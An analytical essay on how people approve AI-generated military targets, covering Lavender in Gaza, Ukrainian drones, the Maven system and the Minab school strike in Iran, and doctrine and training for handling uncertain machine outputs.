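Reports on Gaza concern the Israeli systems Gospel, which proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender, which rates people. In April 2024 the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people.

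About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked several hundred of the people marked as targets by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since Hamas's armed wing has no women.

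That check would catch a wrongly marked woman but not a wrongly marked man. The officers said such men included relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name and men using a phone that a militant once owned. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there wrongly. The reports don't establish how many of them Israel attacked.

The Israeli military denies much of this account. It says it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also says analysts must examine each target independently. A database with scores could still serve as a target list in practice. The dispute is therefore largely about whether analysts made the checks the military says it requires, and no outsider has seen the records that would settle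 it.

### What happens when commanders accept a lower score

The officers who gave the 20-second figure also said that the score required for an attack changed. One said they were under constant pressure to supply more targets, and attacked at a lower score on days without enough high-scoring ones. The Israeli personnel who approved fewer AI-based strikes in experiments had no superior pressing them for targets.

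Later reporting put more emphasis on the rules commanders had set. In December 2024 The Washington Post reported that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. The New York Times reported the same month that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, far more than in earlier wars. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces complied with the law.

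A lower threshold produces more mistaken approvals even if every operator reads the screen correctly. Suppose a calibrated system scores 4,000 men, with 1,000 each at 95%, 90%, 80% and 70%, and operators approve everyone at or above the threshold.

| Required score | Men approved | Wrongly approved | Error rate for all approvals | Error rate for the men just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 5% |
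| 90% | 2,000 | 150 | 7.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 3,000 | 350 | 12% | 20% |
| 70% | 4,000 | 650 | 16% | 30% |

Lowering the requirement from 90% to 70% adds 500 wrongly approved men. The officer who lowered it accepted those mistakes in advance. A study of the operators would find no automation bias, because none of them has misread a score or trusted the software more than its accuracy warrants.

Under the threshold formula, a commander who requires a score of 90% treats a mistaken killing as nine times as bad as the harm averted. Lowering the requirement to 70% reduces that ratio to about 2.3. A shortage of targets changes neither harm, so by itself it is no reason to lower the required score.

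Dropping a corroborating source has a similar effect. Suppose a man's score gives odds of four to one that he is a fighter, and each independent piece of human intelligence is three times as likely to turn up for a fighter as for a civilian. With two pieces, the odds are 36 to one and about 3% of such approvals are mistakes. Dropping one piece lowers the odds to 12 to one and raises the share of mistakes to about 8%.

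The hand-checked sample could not have shown commanders the effect of either change. A sample of 300 would put the error rate at 10%, give or take about three percentage points, but only for the threshold and rules in force when staff drew it. The officers also said the definition of a Hamas operative was sometimes broad enough to include police and civil defence workers. Someone can be affiliated with Hamas without being a lawful target, so even the original 90% may have overstated the share of people on the list whom Israel could lawfully attack.

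### Ukrainian drones that lose their link

In Ukraine, the person authorising an attack is often a pilot steering a small explosive drone by video. Jamming or flying low behind a hill can cut the drone's link to the pilot in the last few hundred metres. Some drones carry a guidance module that can finish the attack if the link fails. The pilot selects a target while the picture is still clear, and the drone keeps following it.

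Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that such autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, 100 drones would score 75 hits instead of 15. If the lock jumps to a friendly vehicle on one flight in 100, the 60 extra hits outweigh that mistake unless it does more than 60 times as much harm as one hit averts. If the two sides' vehicles are close together and the lock jumps on ten flights in 100, that threshold falls to six times.

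A pilot who has identified a vehicle trusts the drone only to keep following it. Letting the drone find its own target requires much more trust, especially as the Russian and Ukrainian armies both use Soviet-designed vehicles. Livingstone (2026) interviewed Ukrainian drone makers about this for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. In the Air Force Times copy of the article, a developer named Matviyuk, of Aero Center, says that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. Aero Center and the other Ukrainian companies interviewed say they leave the final decision to strike to a person because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is too high.

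Matviyuk complains about missed targets, but a person is kept in charge to guard against false ones. Hitting a decoy is less serious than hitting a friendly vehicle or a civilian car, since the crew loses only a drone and a chance to hit something else. Unless drones are scarce, fear of wasting munitions should therefore raise the certainty a crew requires before striking by less than fear of friendly fire does.

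These are manufacturers' views, and they may describe company policy better than what crews do under fire. Jakub Jajcay, who served with a drone unit in Ukraine, published something closer to field data in War on the Rocks in 2025. He reported that 43% of his unit's sorties hit the intended target, or 20–30% if he also counted missions the unit declined because of weather, technical faults or jamming. These figures imply that the unit declined about 30–53% of the missions headquarters requested, mostly because the crew expected the drone not to arrive rather than because they distrusted the weapon.

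### How Maven shortened the path to a strike

The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts most of the steps from detection to attack on one screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in drone or satellite video. A user selects the target, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that Maven proposed the direction of attack and the munitions.

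Many of the targets in Iran came from a database to which specialists had added buildings years earlier, rather than from yellow boxes. An official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said an entry may go without another review until planners consider a strike. Planners can use Maven, which includes Anthropic's language model Claude, to list targets from the database and sort them by measures such as distance or probability of destruction.

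The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS estimates that this was ten times what was possible before Maven. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without worsening judgement. Its evidence for the speed is a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 people. CSIS gives no error rates for either group.

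Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, gives a reason to think little judgement was lost. He estimates that before such software, staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, one person could handle about 33 times as many targets and still spend as long analysing each one. But for 20 people to match 2,000, each must handle 100 times as many targets, which would leave about a third of the earlier analysis time for each target. These are rough figures from different settings, and the software may do some of the analysis too. Even so, saving clerical time accounts for only part of the claimed gain.

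Software analysis only partly makes up for the lost time. Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, and repeated by Air Force Times, show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. The models have improved since then, according to CSIS. The war's best-known mistake began with an old database entry, so these figures do not explain it.

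### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers phoned parents to ask them to collect their children after hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran, according to a reconstruction by the news agency AP (2026). The provincial governor said the missile struck at about 10:45 a.m. (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Munitions hit at least five buildings on the site.

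The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, which was the intended target. Satellite images from 2013 show one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

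Sources disagree about how many people died. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report by Cohen, cites Iranian state media for the highest figure below.

| Source | Total dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| O'Connor | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, a conflict-monitoring group, cited by AP | 157 identified, up to 168 in all | 123 identified |
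| UN and Iranian officials, cited by Livingstone | At least 168 | More than 100 under 12 |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | At least 175 | Scores |
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | 182 | 168 |

AP reports that Iranian state media said 168 people were killed in total, so the highest figure may come from mistaking that total for the number of children. Airwars' count is the best documented, because the group identified 157 of the dead by name.

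The Pentagon has not published its findings. Cohen reports that within a week the first two stages of a standard damage assessment had indicated that the US was responsible. An officer from outside Central Command led a separate inquiry and submitted a report in April. By early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources accuse the Pentagon of damage control. A US official told Cohen, however, that the inquiry replaced the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

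*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the pressure from Congress in July. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that investigators blamed the strike on old intelligence, stale satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. O'Connor confirms that the Pentagon had still not released the findings on 26 November. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

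### Did anyone see a sign of doubt?

An old database entry can look as certain as a new one, because its coordinates are just as precise and a label such as "naval base" doesn't indicate its age. A confidence score may not reveal the problem either. Software could correctly identify a military compound in a 2013 image with 99% confidence, even if the site's use has since changed.

Early accounts suggested that the people who approved the target saw nothing wrong with it. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers look over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but they would have had "little reason to doubt" this one unless they compared new images with old ones.

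CNN gave a different account in July. Its three sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that target intelligence was badly out of date, and two of them attributed this to "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) explains that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a summary of CNN's report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, says that both of the military's target databases indicated that staff had to update the information before using it.

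If those sources are right, senior commanders saw a sign of doubt, but the person who approved this strike may not have. A commander might have waived the update requirement for a whole list, and officers further down could then have received targets that seemed to have passed every check.

A warning that target data is old is also much vaguer than a warning about a school. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carry the age warning and six of those 600 have become civilian sites. A flagged target is still 99% likely to be valid, which is above even a 90% threshold, so a commander might come to treat the warnings as a formality. But commanders could also have had the flagged targets checked first. At half an hour each, 600 checks would take 300 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 38 analysts.

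Yuan reports that analysts were short of time and first updated mobile targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which most threatened American forces. That order was sensible, but it does not explain why unverified buildings stayed on the first day's list, since a building would still be there a week later. Planners may have wanted to strike by surprise, because people and boats leave a base once a war starts. The sources do not mention that reason, and the law requires attackers to verify targets when feasible.

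More specific information existed, but an approver could have spent an hour on the target without seeing it. A US official told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the analyst's note was in a tool not linked to the official target database. A source cited by The New Arab said that a separate surveillance tool had also detected the changes to the site.

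### Was reliance on AI to blame?

O'Connor cites press reports in which US officials blame the strike on old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Albergotti's sources blame the people who built the target lists over many years, and argue that AI might have prevented the strike because even an internet search would have found the school.

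These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Maven could have worked as Palantir designed it and still passed on a bad entry quickly. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error".

The warnings make it hard to call Minab a simple case of automation bias. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* describes them as automated. If commanders accepted the software's list and dismissed its alerts, they relied too much on the list and too little on the alerts. A general order to trust machines less would have been an unreliable remedy, as in the air-defence cases. The alerts were probably simple flags on old records, so rejecting them is weak evidence of commanders'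 attitudes to AI.

Staff cuts may have mattered as much as the software. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told AP that cuts under Hegseth stopped the office from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that the military should not strike. Bryant said it was already well known that the lists were out of date.

### Does fast approval prove uncritical approval?

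Critics often treat short approval times as proof that people are no longer making the decision. RUSI, a London defence think tank, published a commentary on the Iran war arguing that human deliberation had been "compressed to the vanishing point". Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by MyJoyOnline, warns that prioritising speed and scale leaves very little time to check that targets are not civilian.

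The time spent on final approval is a poor measure of the total time spent reviewing a target. Analysts may have studied a bunker for months before an officer approves the strike in ten seconds. The Minab compound had been on file for years, so its total review time may have been long, but the mistake still went uncorrected.

Suppose three reviewers each receive 100 proposals, of which ten are wrong. The first spends 20 seconds on each, sees only an old record, and approves them all. The second spends ten minutes on each with the same record and still approves them all, so the extra time catches no errors. The third spends 20 seconds on each but has a recent image beside the old record, and rejects eight of the ten wrong proposals.

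Speed limits which checks an approver can make. If comparing two satellite images takes three minutes, someone who approves a target in 20 seconds cannot have compared them, though someone else may have done so earlier. Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 9,250 hours at 15 minutes each. An army that plans for 206 hours has decided that its approvers will not examine the underlying intelligence.

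In Gaza, the officers' description of the check is better evidence of uncritical approval than the time it took. Confirming that a target is a man cannot distinguish a fighter from a male civilian, however long the check takes. At Minab, a commander needed only seconds to read a warning that the intelligence was out of date, and acting on the warning would have meant sending the target back or delaying the strike.

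An army could directly test whether officers can tell sound target proposals from wrong ones. It could add proposals it knows to be wrong to a training queue, vary the time allowed, and count how many wrong ones officers approve and how many sound ones they reject. If accuracy stopped improving after 30 seconds, reviewing the same screen for longer would only delay the decision.

Outsiders lack nearly all the figures they would need to assess how people approve AI-generated targets in real operations. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its target-generating system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war and that Israel attacked half of them. That is one of the few public figures close to a rejection rate, but targets can also go unattacked because aircraft are busy or the war ends. For Iran, the public knows how many targets the United States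 struck but not how many the software proposed. With about 1,000 targets struck on the first day, the approval rate would be about 91% if the software proposed 1,100 targets and 10% if it proposed 10,000. Even if outsiders knew the rate, they would not know how many of the rejected targets were sound.

Outsiders also do not know what scores the approvers saw, if any, or how long they spent on each target. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that without privileged access it is difficult to establish what part such software played in a particular attack. The armed forces may not know either. In February 2024 a US air strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. According to Airwars, a military spokesperson now says that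 the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. Without a record of which strikes used AI, the military cannot compare their error rate with that of other strikes.

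## How could doctrine and training prepare people to act on uncertain machine outputs?

CNN's sources said that commanders in the Iran war bypassed warnings that their target data were out of date. A warning changes little unless the person who reads it knows what to do next and has permission to do it. Armed forces write such instructions into doctrine and rehearse them in training, but current policy contains few instructions for handling a doubtful output.

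### What current policy asks for

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2017 and 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Deveraux sets out other clauses that affect how a weapon is used. The armed services must review their training and procedures so that operators understand what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must get new instructions from a person, return to base or destroy itself.

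In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (July 2026) called for an update to the definitions because people still disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" means.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though it is not legally binding. Under its training clause, people who use or approve the use of military AI should understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements that suit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

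Talks on international rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report. The group's chair presented it at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements require human judgement and control and include measures on responsibility. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the member states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

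GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the expert group, asks states to limit an autonomous weapon's target types, area, duration and number of attacks. It also asks them to test the weapon in realistic simulations, train its operators and investigate incidents that may have broken the law. Delegations later changed the text, and Austria complained that a few of them had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

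These clauses don't specify what the captain should do when her tablet displays 80% at dusk. She could approve, refuse or wait, and call any of these an appropriate use of judgement. The training clauses require her army to teach her the software's limits, but not how to act when she reaches one. The UN draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". That would help her decide whether to activate an armed drone, but the draft has no rule for a single truck whose identification is uncertain.

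The Political Declaration and the UN draft both call on states to reduce automation bias, but neither mentions people who reject sound outputs. An army that taught its officers to distrust every recommendation could satisfy both clauses and still lose convoys because those officers rejected sound recommendations.

### Three ways to place human judgement

Deveraux thinks the debate dwells too much on the last seconds of an attack. People design a weapon, give it a mission and choose where and when to use it, so he wants policy to define good judgement across that whole process. His framework has four parts:

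- **Certification:** people who plan or operate autonomous weapons would earn a formal qualification through coursework and graded simulated missions.
- **Authority:** if certified staff have planned a lawful attack, the commander's decision to launch counts as appropriate judgement.
- **Restrictions:** staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, attack areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
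- **Accountability:** units would investigate incidents and might report them to a shared database like the one the Pentagon uses for aviation safety.

Deveraux comes close to giving a rule for acting under doubt when he writes that chaotic situations require less certainty about a target. A planned attack that might kill civilians demands a lot of certainty, while a unit being overwhelmed by the enemy needs less. The threshold formula gives the same result, because the unit has more to lose by holding fire. But Deveraux also accepts less certainty when a mission is "in danger of failure", which commanders can say about many missions. He doesn't specify how much less certainty is acceptable, or who decides that a situation has become chaotic.

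In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Robert Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, proposed seven principles for using such weapons. He writes that only people may start a sequence of actions that could kill, and that they must first have enough information about the system's expected performance, the target and the surroundings. The weapon may then finish the attack without supervision. His example is a bomb dispenser that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds, so approving every hit would take 40 operators.

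When a step in the attack is significantly uncertain, Work holds that people "must take responsibility for the uncertainty". This makes them answerable for the result but doesn't tell them whether to attack. His requirement for sufficient information is more useful to the captain. If nobody has tested her drone at dusk, she can argue that she lacks the information she needs to activate it. But "sufficient" is as open to argument as "appropriate", so her superior can reply that daylight tests are sufficient.

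Under mission command, which the US Army and many allied armies teach, a commander instead explains the purpose of an operation and its limits, then lets subordinates choose how to achieve that purpose. They may depart from the plan if it no longer fits the situation. The captain's superior might tell her that the convoy must cross before dark, that some damage to vehicles is acceptable, and that she must avoid civilian deaths on the market road. She could then weigh a doubtful warning against those aims, even in a situation that nobody foresaw.

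Some of mission command carries over to machines. According to Deveraux, the US delegation to the UN argued in 2018 that a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters compound could operate within a commander's intent much as artillery does. However, a good lieutenant who finds a school where the map shows a barracks will call off the attack without needing a rule about schools. A weapon can do this only if someone has built in the ability to recognise the school. If a weapon cannot complete its mission within its limits, the US directive does not let it continue under a broader intent. Mission command also relies on trust that people build by training together, but a software update can change a machine's behaviour overnight.

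Mission command therefore suits the officer better than the weapon, because she needs room to interpret a doubtful output and the weapon's limits must not depend on interpretation. The drawback is that two captains on the same road might require very different levels of certainty before acting. Work supports his principles with the history of earlier weapons, and Deveraux applies his framework to imagined missions. Neither offers experimental evidence that people make fewer mistakes under his proposal.

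### How much should commanders delegate?

Supporters of delegation think that commanders need clearer permission to use autonomous weapons. According to Work, compulsory live supervision could make commanders go back to using unguided weapons, which are less precise and may kill more civilians. He also cites an analysis of Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and people made most of those errors. This shows that people are a poor benchmark, but not that a machine would have done better with the same targets.

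The Pentagon is moving towards wider use of drones and robotic systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for them is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because they might attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because other objects can change status between activation and attack. For example, a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon.

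In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks for a ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) also asked negotiators to put the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control". Without that word, "control" could mean control by software.

Much of the dispute is about whether people can exercise judgement indirectly, before a system selects its target. The chair of the UN talks put this question to delegations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Türkiye evidently thinks they can, since its delegate denies in a United Nations transcript that the agreed text requires constant direct control at every phase. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control.

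Work's history of American weapons suggests that the answer depends on where a weapon is used and what it targets. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that listened for submarines and released a torpedo at them. The risk of a mistake was very low, because the mine ignored surface ships, civilians had nothing at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. The Pentagon later developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It worked in tests, but leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong target, especially over a larger area or a longer mission.

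The two sides are therefore closer on tanks and warships than on trucks and people. Deveraux imagines weapons circling above an enemy supply road with permission to attack any group of three or more vehicles, a description that an aid convoy would also fit. The ICRC's rule would spare any truck that is a military target only because of its cargo, but the enemy could then move ammunition in ordinary trucks without fear of autonomous attack. Whether it is worse to risk hitting an aid convoy or to let the ammunition through depends on how many civilian convoys use the road, so a commander who doesn't know that has a poor case for activating the weapons.

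The case for banning autonomous weapons is stronger when the targets are people, because a soldier can surrender in a second and a weapon may fail to recognise the surrender. Deveraux expects technology to solve this problem eventually, but he accepts that autonomous weapons need not target soldiers on foot and suggests that policy could forbid such weapons from attacking people.

### Rules and displays for a doubtful output

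Eight more specific measures could help someone who has already received a doubtful output. The table lists the closest test of each one.

| Measure | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Criteria set before the mission | No controlled test found |
| Confidence, source and age on the display | Pilots in a flight simulator; Israeli military personnel judging proposed strikes |
| An explicit "unknown" output | People identifying animals in photographs |
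| A second, independent source | Routine military practice, but no controlled test found |
| A minimum decision time | Adults choosing healthier ingredients online |
| Practice with failing systems | 24 people running a simulated industrial process |
| Recorded reasons | People in a flight simulation who had to account for their performance |
| Rules on reasonable error | No controlled test found |

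**Engagement criteria** let a superior decide, with time to think, how to weigh a mistaken strike against a missed threat. The officer authorising the strike then only has to check whether the conditions hold. For example, she might be allowed to fire at a vehicle only if a live image less than a minute old shows a weapon and nobody else is within 100 metres. Such conditions are safer than a minimum confidence score because the same score can mean a different likelihood of being right when the light or the base rate changes.

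Armed forces can test criteria in written scenarios before applying them. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) provides land, sea and air scenarios for testing rules of engagement and training senior decision-makers. By design, the scenarios come without legal conclusions, so each force must work out its own answers.

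Fixed criteria will sometimes be wrong for the situation, and enemies can learn them. A mortar crew that discovers the 100-metre rule will park beside a farmhouse. People can also loosen the criteria under pressure, as the Israeli officers described when commanders wanted more targets. One safeguard is to require a signed order from a senior officer, with reasons, before anyone loosens the criteria.

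**Better displays** would show what a score is based on. The captain's tablet could read "80% correct in daylight trials; not tested at dusk; mortar report 40 minutes old". McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a similar display with 30 instructor pilots, who used a decision aid to handle icing in a flight simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and half also saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had fewer icing-related stalls and more often reversed their first response when it wasn't working.

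This is encouraging because the pilots were professionals with little time. But they could see whether their response was working and correct it, whereas the captain cannot call back a missile. The Israeli experiments on explanations involved strikes but did not count errors. Extra detail also takes time to read.

**An "unknown" output** stops software from forcing every object into a category. It is useful only when somebody can find out more. Let *k* be the harm that checking causes, mainly through delay, and suppose that a check always settles the question. With *p*, *B* and *C* as before, striking now causes an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C* and holding fire causes *pB*. Checking is better than both when

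*k*/*B* < *p* < 1 − *k*/*C*.

If *C* = 3*B* and the loss from making a check is 0.15*B*, the software should display "unknown" for any probability between 15% and 95%. If delay raises that loss to 0.6*B*, the range shrinks to 60–80%. At 0.75*B* the range disappears, and the officer does best to decide immediately. A fixed range will therefore lead officers to check too often in an emergency or too rarely when there is less urgency.

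Bondi and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied how to present uncertain outputs to people. Participants identified animals in photographs that an AI system had passed to them because it was unsure. They did best when they were told that the system had deferred to them but were not shown its guess. A tablet that displays "unknown, possibly armed" reveals the system's guess, so it might lose much of the benefit of deferring to a person.

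The naval accidents show that the label "unknown" needs an instruction attached. Standing orders on the Vincennes turned "unknown" into "assumed enemy", and the Gettysburg's crew mistook "unknown" jets for missiles. A developer could also abuse the label by using it for every hard case, which would improve the software's measured accuracy but leave those decisions to people.

### A second look

A second source helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first source's, so doctrine should define what counts as independent. A reasonable rule would require the second source to use a different sensor, different processing and a different original report from the first.

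Doctrine should also cover missing transponder replies. A crew could test its equipment by querying a known friendly aircraft at the start of each watch and after any fault. This test might have alerted the Gettysburg's crew to their faulty equipment.

Requiring two sensors for approval means crews will miss some threats, and an enemy who knows the rule has to jam only one sensor to block approval. The rule therefore needs a fallback, such as letting a more senior officer approve on one source when troops are already under fire.

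**A minimum decision time** prevents instant approval. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose substitute ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some had to wait for the advice, some had to answer before seeing it, and others had to ask for it. Together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than ordinary explanations did. The most helpful designs were also the least liked, so officers may try to get around a similar rule.

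Spending longer on the same old record gives the officer no new information, so the approval button could unlock only after the officer has opened a recent image and a minimum time has passed. That minimum should depend on the target, because a strike on most buildings can wait ten minutes, but the same delay would be fatal with a missile on its way.

### Practice, records and blame

**Practice with failing systems** shows people what a fault looks like before they meet one in combat. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a diagnostic aid. Those who experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. The training reduced the risk of following wrong advice but did not remove it.

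Rare faults are hard to teach realistically. If software fails on 2% of targets, a trainee needs 149 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Instructors can plant more failures, but trainees may then expect too many and start rejecting good warnings. A course could begin with frequent failures so that trainees learn the signs, then switch to a realistic rate so that they learn how often to expect failures.

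Officers also need to find out after each decision whether they were right. The exercises should include correct warnings as well as false ones, because otherwise an officer can get a perfect score by refusing everything. Deveraux's graded missions could count how often an officer acts on a false warning and how often they refuse to act on a correct one, and fail anyone who makes too many of either error. The main drawback is that officers would have to repeat the training, because each major software update may bring new faults.

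The Pentagon could build training on uncertain machine outputs into robotics careers from the start. Vincent reports that the memo on the new command set 4 December 2026 as the date for directing the services on career fields in robotics. The West Point cadets' results are a reason to try such training, but they don't prove that it works.

Requiring officers to record their reasons makes them think about how they would defend a decision. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The study tested accountability rather than written reasons, and if officers choose reasons from a menu, a tired officer may pick the first one.

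Records should cover refusals too. Work's seventh principle requires an investigation after an unintended attack on non-combatants, and Deveraux's database would collect mishaps. Neither would record a correct warning that an officer rejected, unless an attack followed. An army could find such cases by comparing a random sample of refusals with later intelligence. If analysts could establish the truth in 300 sampled cases out of 10,000 refusals, they could estimate the share of all refusals in which the warning was correct to within about six percentage points.

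**Rules on reasonable error** would reduce the incentive to choose whichever mistake brings less blame. The UN draft establishes that people and states, not machines, remain responsible, but it does not divide responsibility between the captain and those who tested the software, supplied its data or set its threshold. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control. By that reasoning, an inquiry should not blame the captain for a fault that her tablet did not show.

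A clear rule could hold the officer deciding on a strike responsible for applying the criteria, reading the warnings and recording her reasons honestly. The officer who set the criteria would answer for them, and testers would answer for any known faults they failed to report. The rule should protect reasonable refusals as well as reasonable strikes, because excusing only one would push officers towards it. Deveraux points out that an incident need not end a commander's career, and that investigations can improve the system. However, officers may learn to complete the steps without thinking. Bereaved families may also find that nobody is to blame, so a state that adopts such a rule should still accept responsibility for the deaths and pay compensation.

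### The same track under three rules

In another invented case, a radar detects an object flying at 200 km/h about 300 metres above the sea. It could be an attack drone or a light aircraft. It does not answer a transponder query, and a classifier gives an 80% score for a drone.

Testers calibrated that score on equal numbers of drones and aircraft, so the classifier's evidence is four times as likely to come from a drone as from an aircraft. Suppose the silence is five times as likely to come from a drone. If these two signs are independent, together they are 20 times as likely to come from a drone. If a camera also identifies a drone, this figure is multiplied by nine.

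The same object might appear near a harbour on an ordinary day in wartime, near that harbour during a missile attack, or near a ship beside a civilian air route in peacetime.

| | Harbour, ordinary day | Harbour, missile attack | Near a civilian air route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of such objects that are hostile | 1 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm from a mistaken shot (*C*) | 4*B* | *B* | 19*B* |
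| Certainty required | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| Chance it is hostile, from the classifier and silence | 69% | 99% | 2% |
| Chance if the camera agrees | 95% | 99.9% | 15% |
| Default action | Hold fire and check | Fire | Hold fire and identify |

The required certainty depends on how much harm a mistaken shot would cause and how much harm firing would prevent. On an ordinary day, a mistaken shot would probably kill the pilot of a light aircraft, while people on the piers have time to take cover from a drone. During the missile attack, the authorities have closed the airspace, so a mistaken shot would most likely destroy one of the harbour's own drones. Beside the air route, it might bring down a small passenger plane and start an international crisis. The ship can also wait and fire later, so firing immediately prevents little harm.

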